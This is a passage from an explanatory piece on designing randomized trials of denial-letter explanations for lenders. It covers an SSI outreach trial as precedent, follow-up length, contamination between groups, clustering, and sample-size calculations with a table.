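The Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES) ran a trial like this with older Americans who might qualify for Supplemental Security Income, a monthly payment for people with little money. OES's *Letters to adults 65 or older increased SSI awards by 340%* (2018) reports that 6% of those who got a letter applied within nine months, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Payments went to 2.3% of the first group and 0.5% of the second. The letters raised the application rate by 5 percentage points but the award rate by only 1.8, so nearly two-thirds of the extra applications had not led to an award, though some may still have been awaiting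 a decision. Hemmeter, Phillips and colleagues (2025), who published the full results for about four million people, describe a modest trade-off between more applications and a lower chance that each succeeds. The people in the trial had not just been refused anything, but the method would suit denials well. According to OES's *Increasing SSI Uptake*, the researchers took applications, awards and payments from the agency's own records, so they didn't rely on people's memory.

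The lender has to follow people for long enough to see whether they succeed. Amina can't succeed before 10 April, so a trial that stopped after three months would count only people who reapplied too early. Her trial should run until the lender has decided every application made by 9 June.

Agents could also weaken the comparison by giving the new advice to customers in the other group. The lender can prevent this by assigning each agent to one version, but an agent's customers tend to behave alike, so the test then needs more people. With ten customers per agent and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, it needs 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many.

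### How many people the trial needs

Suppose 20% of people take the step after the old notice, and the lender wants to detect a rise to 30%. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding the rise if it is real (80% power). With p₁ and p₂ as the two shares and p̄ as their average, the number in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

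The numerator is (1.200 + 0.512)² ≈ 2.93 and the denominator is 0.01. Dividing them gives just over 293, so the lender needs 294 people in each group.

A test needs far more participants to learn about weak readers separately. The table includes a calculation for approvals, which assumes that 40% of people who act succeed, as in the pilot.

| What the lender wants to detect | People in each group | Groups | Total |
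|---|---|---|---|
| Action rises from 20% to 30% overall | 294 | 2 | 588 |
| The same rise among weak readers and good readers separately | 294 | 4 | 1,176 |
| The same rise among weak readers, if they are 26% of an unsorted sample | 1,131 | 2 | 2,262 |
| A gain of 10 points for good readers and none for weak readers | 542 | 4 | 2,168 |
| A gain of 10 points for good readers and 5 for weak readers | 2,253 | 4 | 9,012 |
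| Approvals rise from 8% to 12% overall | 882 | 2 | 1,764 |

The fourth and fifth rows are for a trial that has to show that the explanation helps one group of readers more than the other. Finding a gain among good readers and no significant gain among weak readers would not show this, because the result for weak readers might be due to chance. If the difference between the two groups' gains is half as large, the trial needs roughly four times as many people.

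A lender that denies 50 people a week could recruit 588 in 12 weeks. Recruiting 9,012 would take about three and a half years, even if half of its applicants were weak readers, and the lender would probably have changed its rule by then. Several lenders could pool their results if each one's advice had passed the check against its own rules. A small lender working alone would do better to recruit only weak readers, since 588 of them are enough to show whether the new explanation helps the people it was written for.
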